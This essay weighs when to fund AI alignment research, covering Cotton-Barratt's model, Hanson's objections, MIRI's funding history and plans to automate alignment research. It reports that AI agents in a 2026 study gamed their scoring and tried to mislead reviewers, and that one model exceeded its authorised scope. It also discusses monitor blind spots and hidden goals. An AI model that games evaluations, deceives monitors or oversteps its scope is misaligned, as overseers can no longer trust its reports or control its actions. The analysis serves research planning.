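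Cotton-Barratt compared research aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with research aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now ("later"):

*value of soon-work ÷ value of later-work = (p_S ÷ p_L) × (n_S ÷ n_L) × (r_L ÷ r_S)*

- *p* is the probability of each case.
- *n* is how relevant research done today would be to it.
- *r* is the total research that each problem will receive in time.

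Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. Multiplied together, these make work on the soon case about 3.3 times as valuable as work on the later case, even though they judged the soon case less than a quarter as likely.

This model assumes that research today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also modelled the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. An extra 1% today then means 1% more research at every later date, so the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already received. By the median estimate, the later problem had received three times as much. The ratio falls to 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes later-work about 1.5 times as valuable. He expects the truth to lie between the two models.

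The inputs are guesses by at most eight people. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the first model gives a ratio of 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concludes only that both kinds of work deserve attention and that researchers may be neglecting the possibility that AI comes soon. He suspects one cause is embarrassment, since someone who spends twenty years preparing for an outcome with a 1% chance will probably seem to have wasted that time.

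His 20-year period ends in 2035, and opinion has moved towards the soon case since he wrote. The forecasting platforms' 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030 would make the ratio of probabilities at least 1. If his other medians still held, work aimed at the soon case would be at least 15 times as valuable as work aimed at the later case in the first model, and at least three times as valuable in the second. But those medians are also out of date, and anyone who shares the expert panel's median of 2050 would still think the later case more likely. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that such deep uncertainty should shape the field's whole portfolio of work.

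### Research that nobody can hurry

Some research has to happen in sequence. For example, developers cannot test whether a model's values survive further training until they have found a way to instil those values. Late funding can pay for more researchers, but it cannot replace the years they could have spent building on each other's results.

Jones's growth equation gives a rough estimate of the cost of speeding up research. If λ is 0.6, a tenfold increase in speed takes about 46 times as many researchers, because 46^0.6 is roughly 10. Compressing ten years of research into one would then cost 4.6 times as much in salaries as doing it steadily. Later researchers would have to be 4.6 times as productive for waiting to break even.

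AIs that think faster and cost less than human researchers could weaken this argument, but they would still have to wait for experiments. A programme with ten consecutive stages, each needing three months of training and testing, would take two and a half years however many researchers joined. It could be finished within a five-year takeoff but not a one-year one.

It is unclear how much alignment research has this structure. The later stages may also depend on systems that do not exist yet, in which case an early start would help only with the first few stages. The argument is therefore stronger for starting now on research that other work must build on than for doing all research early.

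### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, accepts that developers should think about how to control their own systems, since they would lose their investment and face lawsuits if they failed, but he denies that the rest of society needs to make large efforts far ahead of time. Firms, cities and nations are already more powerful than most individuals, and law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them in check. He sees no obvious reason why these should stop working for organisations that use AI.

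He allows two exceptions. One is a local explosion, in which a small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours to months. The other is wanting to keep all future generations under the control of people alive today, which he considers very hard and not obviously worthwhile. In his view, then, a fast takeoff alone doesn't justify early effort, because the whole world could speed up without any one team pulling ahead.

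In a 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, Hanson added that money spent now could be used for other things, and that concrete signs of trouble will appear before it is too late. The companies' quick response to the incidents of 2026 partly supports his view, though the slow progress of federal law does not.

His confidence in ordinary incentives is harder to defend for very large harms. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $100 trillion of damage, its owners bear at most 1% of the loss, so they have too little reason to prevent it. His safeguards also depend on people keeping their influence over courts, markets and governments. Kulveit and colleagues expect that influence to fade as AI develops gradually, without any local explosion.

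### Whether work on unknown designs is wasted

Hanson also argues that early researchers do not know what they are trying to control. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his comparison with the year 1500, when people could have done little to work out how to control twentieth-century organisations and weapons. It replies that the disagreement depends on takeoff speed, because people can learn from real systems only if those systems stay controllable for long enough.

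In the worked example, a unit of research done now is still worth 0.002 even if AI designs change so much that it is useless when AI arrives late. That value comes from the early case, and it is 2.5 times the value of a postponed unit. Designs are also less likely to change completely before an early date. Waiting would be better only if present research were mostly irrelevant even to systems built within a few years.

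The objection was stronger in 2017 than it is now, because researchers can now run experiments on language models, which may well resemble the first systems able to do most AI research. It still applies to theory meant for designs nobody has built, such as much of MIRI's early agenda. The philosopher William MacAskill views early theory more favourably. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the influence of foundational work on misalignment was one reason for working on other problems in advance himself.

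### The plan to use AI researchers

A comment on *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* suggests that people could use friendlier AI systems to help control the others. AI companies now have a more detailed version of this idea, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes. People first confirm that a fairly weak AI agent is not pursuing a hidden goal. Copies of that agent then help to align its successor and collect evidence that the successor is safe. If the evidence is good enough, the successor joins them and does the same for the next generation. People hand over more of the work each time.

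If this succeeds, it is the best argument for waiting. In a recent study, Anthropic's researchers paid human experts $150 an hour, while an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run. At equal quality, a dollar would buy about 37 times as much research from AI, far more than the 3.5-fold gain the worked example requires.

The plan may also be hard to avoid. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that refusing to rely on AI for more and more decisions will become uncompetitive as systems improve. It recommends handing over full responsibility only to systems slightly above the minimum ability required. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks the approach has a real chance of working but could fail in many ways.

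### Anthropic's August 2026 study

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment at Anthropic by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that AI agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) later extended the test to ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

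For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small open model. Each agent first read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results. It then proposed a method in a short paper, which it could not change after seeing the outcome. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent started again. Each run lasted up to 48 hours.

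Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour each method closed on three to five benchmarks, then combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks would therefore score zero, instead of the 60% an ordinary average would give. This kept the agents from neglecting the hardest benchmark. The rules also barred the agents from copying a stronger model's answers and disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

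Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six researchers averaged 20%. But the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents could choose the best of about 150 scored attempts. Some of those scores will have been high by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the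 comparison as a direct contest.

Human guidance made no measurable difference. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

They also tested a setup closer to the chain of generations. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The comparison favours Sonnet 5 because the score came from the same kind of simulated conversations it had optimised against. The early version had also received some training relevant to alignment before Sonnet 5 began.

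### What the agents could not do

The agents worked on failures that people had already identified and learned to measure. If nobody has noticed a failure, there is no benchmark to improve. Benchmark quality also mattered, since methods optimised on only one benchmark did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Khursheed and colleagues found that training on a constitution gave only partial protection under those conditions.

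The agents also benefited from short experiments. With five agents working in parallel, 150 attempts at 30 minutes each take about 15 hours of training. Some failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days. If each attempt took three days, the same search would last three months. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

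The agents also cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. However, the monitor was the same model as the agents, so they could share blind spots. Anthropic also notes that Opus 4.8 usually reveals its misbehaviour in its written reasoning, which future models may not do.

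### The problem of circularity

The plan is partly circular, because people need an AI they can trust before they can rely on it to make the next one trustworthy. One way to avoid this is to check the AI's research instead of trusting the AI. That worked in Anthropic's study because the benchmarks and success criteria existed in advance.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that checking will fail for the most important judgements even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. One such judgement is whether good test results mean that a much more capable system is safe. Experts disagree about such questions and can be wrong in consistent ways. An AI trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

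Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose people begin with even odds that a new system has a hidden goal, and ten studies each double the odds that it does not. If the studies are independent, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them worthless. The chance of a hidden goal is then about 5%, fifty times higher, although each study looks the same.

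Anthropic's agents showed early signs of such overlap. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, and for power-seeking, 95% used closely related techniques. Human researchers also tend to favor popular methods, but they do not all share the same training.

Science usually recovers from errors because later work exposes them. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that this favours capabilities research. Revenue and other concrete results eventually show whether an AI is capable, and a company can try again after a failure. If people wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may not get another attempt.

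Errors can also accumulate along the chain. If each generation has a 98% chance of correctly judging the next, all ten handovers in a chain would succeed about 82% of the time. Larger steps would mean fewer handovers but make each one harder. Sonnet 5 and the early Opus 4.8 were two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the field's recent pace. If effective compute grew sixfold from one generation to the next, the gap would be about 12 points. Nobody has tested the method across a gap that large.

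AIs can still do useful research despite these objections, but the objections change what people should fund first. Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing oversight methods on questions that experts can answer and non-experts cannot, to show when the methods fail. This work has to come before people hand research over to AIs, because it determines whether anyone can trust what the AIs produce.

### Problems that cannot wait for superintelligence

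MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask when people can leave a problem to aligned superintelligence. They identify three situations in which waiting may be a mistake:

- The problem arises before the help does. A leader might use obedient AI to seize power before anyone has built a superintelligence.
- The problem arises later, but the chance to solve it closes early. Countries may find it easier to agree on rules for resources in space before one of them can take most of those resources for itself.
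- Action now would change when and how people use the help. An adviser that is always right achieves nothing if leaders refuse to listen to it or get access to it too late.

Safe goal specification falls under the first of these, because an aligned superintelligence cannot exist until someone has solved the problem. People can leave the later stages to AI that is only somewhat more capable than today's, but they have to align that AI themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more broadly that solving alignment would not remove the need to prepare for other problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the legal status of AI systems as an example, since early decisions about their rights could be hard to reverse.

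### Which path each argument depends on

The case for research in advance is mostly a case about fast takeoffs, while the case for waiting assumes a gradual one.

| Argument | On a fast path | On a gradual path |
|---|---|---|
| Early research is scarce, so each unit matters more | Strong, because little research follows the first warnings | Weak, if warnings bring in many more researchers |
| Some research has to happen in sequence | Strong, because long programmes do not fit | Weaker, because many of them do |
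| Society should wait for real systems and clear signs | Fails if one team overtakes everyone else | Strong, if institutions still answer to people |
| AI researchers can do the work | Large steps between generations and little time to check | Smaller steps and more time to build tests |
| Superintelligence can solve the remaining problems | Help comes sooner, but chances to act close quickly | More problems arise before the help does |

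Whether early work will be wasted depends more on when human-level AI arrives than on how fast takeoff is. If human-level AI is two years away, it will probably resemble current systems even if the takeoff that follows is slow.

To compare the two paths using the model from the worked example, suppose that 100 units of research exist by the end of a fast takeoff and 10,000 by the end of a gradual one, because the warnings prompt much more work. Suppose also that research done during a gradual takeoff is five times as productive. Waiting for the warnings is then better only if the chance of a fast takeoff is below about 4%. Hanson could reasonably put the chance of a local explosion below that, but in all the simulations a fast takeoff is much more likely.

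The result changes if much of the early research fails. If nine-tenths of it turned out to be useless on both paths, waiting would be the better choice whenever the chance of a fast path was below about 33%. The decision therefore depends as much on the quality of the research that money can buy today as on the speed of takeoff.

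## What early funding has bought and what it may have cost

MIRI, which began in 2000, is the longest-running case of funders paying for theory in advance. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recalls in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that it first aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to reject that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe. Outsiders assessed its work in 2012, 2016 and 2017, long enough ago that we can compare their predictions with what happened.

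### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend the institute, then called the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, raised three objections to the institute's research.

He doubted that anyone could prove an AI's goals safe before switching it on. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

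He also thought the institute had ignored a safer design. The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent that acts to achieve a goal, whereas most software is a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. A tool with human-level ability could help people work out how to build a safe agent, which might make all the earlier theory unnecessary.

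Finally, Karnofsky argued that the theory would matter only if AI suddenly reached human level, because otherwise weaker AI would first change the world so much that the theory would no longer apply. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

His complaints about the institute as an organisation included its lack of impressive endorsements, its few ways to test its own performance, and the theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He advised donors who cared about the cause to set money aside for future organisations. He also rejected the argument that such high stakes justify a donation however small its chance of helping.

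The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, accepted much of the organisational criticism. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he described reforms such as having three or four people regularly check the bank accounts. Yudkowsky answered the objection about tools by arguing that a tool that plans better than people still has to model the world, search for a plan and explain it to the user, and that each step can go wrong. A chess program can recommend a move, but its full reason is a search through billions of positions that no player could check. He added that much software, such as high-frequency trading programs, already acts without human approval.

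Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about agents. AI companies now build them deliberately, because a system that waits for approval at every step saves less work. But Karnofsky was right about the value of testing. The most useful recent evidence on goal specification comes from experiments on real models, and the plan to have AI do alignment research is similar to how he expected advanced tools to help.

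### The reviews behind the grants

Karnofsky later became executive director of Open Philanthropy, which gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, the institute's largest grant up to then, according to MIRI (2016). Open Philanthropy found the research so hard to judge that it organised an unusually thorough review. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy sent four of them to its technical advisers, who included Christiano and Amodei, and to eight outside academics. Two people reviewed the fifth, which was unpublished, after seeing it presented. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at the foundation, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

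Reviewers found most of the work technically difficult but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that the total output was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning (the training of large neural networks) led to transformative AI within 20 years, the scenario most forecasters now take seriously.

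The review had weaknesses. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured newer staff. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

Open Philanthropy considered anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year defensible. It chose $500,000 partly because its own assessment might be wrong, and because MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right values in depth as early as 2001, when few others were working on it. It also wanted to recognise the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. So the grant did not depend mainly on the quality of the research the reviewers had read.

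In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. A highly regarded machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them. That review was the main reason Open Philanthropy thought the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, though most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

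### Dewey's estimate

In his own assessment, published in 2017, Dewey gave about a 20% chance that MIRI's theory of reliable agents, once mature, would significantly help developers build safe AI if little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other research.

He mainly doubted that the theory would apply to real systems. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone design an AI system or fix one. He thought it more promising to train AI on human examples and feedback, partly because this suited existing methods.

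Soares, by then MIRI's director, replied that basic theory often tells engineers which tools to use and whether they are making progress. He compared early design mistakes to a 1970s choice about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security flaws decades later. The comparison shows how a small early decision can become hard to reverse, but someone could have learned to avoid that mistake from experience with earlier programs, without a general theory of computation.

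Dewey nevertheless wanted to keep funding the work at about its existing scale, because few others would pay for it and continued research would show whether he had underestimated it. A comment on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI’s Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes a similar argument, that a field should cover a range of reasonable assumptions, including ones no other group is exploring.

He also expected that if a lack of basic theory proved dangerous, some informative failures would probably appear in weaker systems first, giving researchers time to respond. This assumes that progress will be fairly gradual. He acknowledged that some failures, such as Bostrom's treacherous turn, might appear only in very capable systems.

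### MIRI's own verdict

Open Philanthropy continued to support the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with a grant of $2.65 million over two years, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that the institute received $4.38 million from the foundation in 2020, and that the research programme MIRI had started in 2017 had "largely failed".

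This programme was different from the theory that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. MIRI had tried to find a new technical foundation for AI that would be easier to align than systems built with today's training methods. Soares could not tell whether the programme had not succeeded because of poor execution, a flawed theory or the difficulty of the subject. Outsiders had little chance of finding out, since MIRI kept most of the work private.

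By 2024 the institute had concluded that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster" (MIRI, 2024). It now prioritises persuading governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, although it still supports a small amount of technical work.

Some people close to MIRI disagreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, argued in a note to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that research remained the institute's greatest strength and that it should do more experiments and help regulators develop safety standards. A reader replied that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence about whether it could be solved.

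MIRI's experience is strong evidence that its 2017 programme did not work, but much weaker evidence about other approaches. That programme deliberately avoided the methods behind current AI. After MIRI reached its verdict, Anthropic used those methods in experiments that taught models the reasons for good behaviour. These experiments do not refute MIRI, which is mainly concerned with systems far more capable than the ones Anthropic tested.

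### Three standards of success

The first way to judge the early funding is by how much its results are used, and by that standard the return has been small. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, or between $27 million and $39 million in total. Companies now train their models mainly with methods that MIRI did not develop, although an influential programme for learning from human feedback built partly on MIRI's work.

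MIRI has done better at developing people and organisations. Open Philanthropy credited it with inspiring or assisting other researchers and giving early support to two organisations that the foundation later funded. Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI, went on to lead Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Some of these people would probably have entered the field anyway, so MIRI doesn't deserve credit for all of their later work.

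MIRI's strongest record is in identifying problems. Dewey observed that researchers at a Berkeley centre had taken up its questions about specifying values and tolerating errors, and that the centre's founder, Stuart Russell, had made value alignment a central theme of his work. But Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to work on it.

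Funders who judge research only by its results would have underestimated MIRI, which was also useful for identifying problems. But that record does not justify unlimited spending on theory, because much of the benefit came before the large grants.

### When safety research makes AI more useful

Practical safety research could do harm by bringing dangerous AI closer, whereas theory that nobody uses just wastes money. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers. Christiano helped develop RLHF as alignment research, but it also made models much better products. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, came out later that year.

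Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers need basic methods before they can study harder alignment problems, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more profitable. Holding it back could also have left models with abilities that nobody had noticed. Progress would then have looked slower for a while and jumped once developers found a way to use those abilities.

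Critics reply that ChatGPT's success drew money and talent into AI and intensified competition between companies. Both sides may be partly right, since work by safety researchers can make an inevitable method arrive earlier, and the dispute is over how much earlier.

Suppose the alignment field produces 100 units of research a year, and a project adds 10 units but also brings human-level AI forward. If AI arrives a month earlier, the field loses about 8 units, so the project's net contribution is only about 2. If AI arrives about five weeks earlier, the net contribution falls to zero. This break-even point could be higher if the project's results are unusually important, or lower if earlier AI also leaves governments less time to prepare.

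Capability gains can also distort the measurement of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into one score, using the single dimension that explained most of the differences between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched.

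If a safety benchmark ranks models in almost the same order as their general capability, a company can improve its safety result just by training a larger model. Several popular benchmarks came close to this, including one that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Other benchmarks gave different results. For example, more capable models tended to do worse on a test for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, because they had more of it.

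The method is a useful check on claims of progress, but a safety property can still be important when the correlation is high. For example, a more capable model may really be more truthful. A low correlation also does not prove that a benchmark measures something that matters in dangerous systems.

Later work has shown that safety and capability don't always improve together. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, AI agents reduced several of a model's known failures without clearly lowering its general abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks but did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A funder can therefore look for research that improves behaviour at a fixed level of capability, which is less likely to speed up AI development than research that makes models better at everything.

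### How much alignment research receives

Totals for safety spending are hard to interpret because they include different kinds of spending. For example, MIRI (2025) projected a budget of about $8 million for 2026, of which only $2.3 million was for research, much of it on governance. Counting the whole budget as alignment research would overstate spending on alignment several times over.

MIRI's income has nevertheless grown since it changed direction. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from the latest fundraiser, including matching funds. MIRI then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune has paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. The total of $16.3 million is more than twice what MIRI spent in 2025.

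Larger sums go directly to technical work. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving later that year, announced that it expected to spend roughly $40 million on one round of grants for technical safety research. In July, the UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project with an initial £15 million (about $20 million) from several partners for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Neither figure is a yearly total for the field.

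The two funds together come to about 3.5% of the estimated $1.7 billion that OpenAI alone spent on salaries and research compute in 2024. This comparison leaves out the alignment teams inside AI companies, which may well spend more than outside funders do, but the companies do not publish comparable figures. If the 100 or more employees whom Anthropic was moving to safety and security each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be at least $50 million a year, almost as much as the two funds combined, though some of that would pay for ordinary security.

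Published funding figures therefore cannot show whether alignment research as a whole is short of money. But according to the same figures, outside researchers, who are freer to criticise a company's methods, have very little funding by the industry's standards.

### What else the money could buy

The same money could help slow AI development, improve its regulation or prepare society for its effects. MIRI now favours slowing development. Its *Announcing* (2026) describes a sample treaty intended to show that a worldwide halt to frontier AI development is possible. MIRI also wants to work out which laws and technologies governments would need to monitor AI chips.

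Cotton-Barratt's model gives a rough estimate of the trade-off between research and delay. Suppose a solution takes between 10 and 100,000 units of research, and the field, working at 100 units a year, will have completed 300 by the time human-level AI arrives. A grant that adds 10 units raises the chance of success by about 0.4 percentage points, while a one-year delay adds 100 units and raises it by about 3.1 points. The same grant would therefore do more good in a campaign for delay if it raised the chance of a one-year delay by more than about 11 percentage points. Few grants of that size could plausibly do so, but a delay would also help with dangers other than misalignment.

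On a more pessimistic view, solving alignment takes at least 10,000 units. Neither the grant nor a one-year pause would then achieve much, and the field would need almost a century to finish at its present rate. This is roughly why MIRI wants an open-ended halt. Soares and Yudkowsky go further and think people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the enhanced researchers.

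Slowing development appeals most to people who expect a fast takeoff and doubt that alignment research can finish in time. They must also believe that governments can agree before the takeoff starts, since there would be little time to negotiate during it. For people who are less sure, MIRI has suggested a compromise called an "off switch", in which governments would prepare the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects and decide later whether to use them.

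The case for funding other kinds of governance depends less on alignment being extremely hard. Rules against secret loyalties and exclusive access to AI are worth funding even if alignment succeeds, and they matter most if takeoff is fast. Audits and reporting requirements work best if takeoff lasts long enough for officials to act on what they learn.

Spending on resilience, such as medical defences and stronger institutions, makes the most sense if AI spreads gradually and causes many separate harms. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it because they expect institutions to have decades to adapt. Such spending would do little against a system that gained a decisive advantage within months. Someone who expects gradual disempowerment would also want institutions that keep people in control.

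Advocacy and policy work are at least as hard to evaluate as theory. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organisations that have to justify their strategies to donors. MIRI reports that several members of Congress said Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had influenced their thinking, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of this influence will lead to action.
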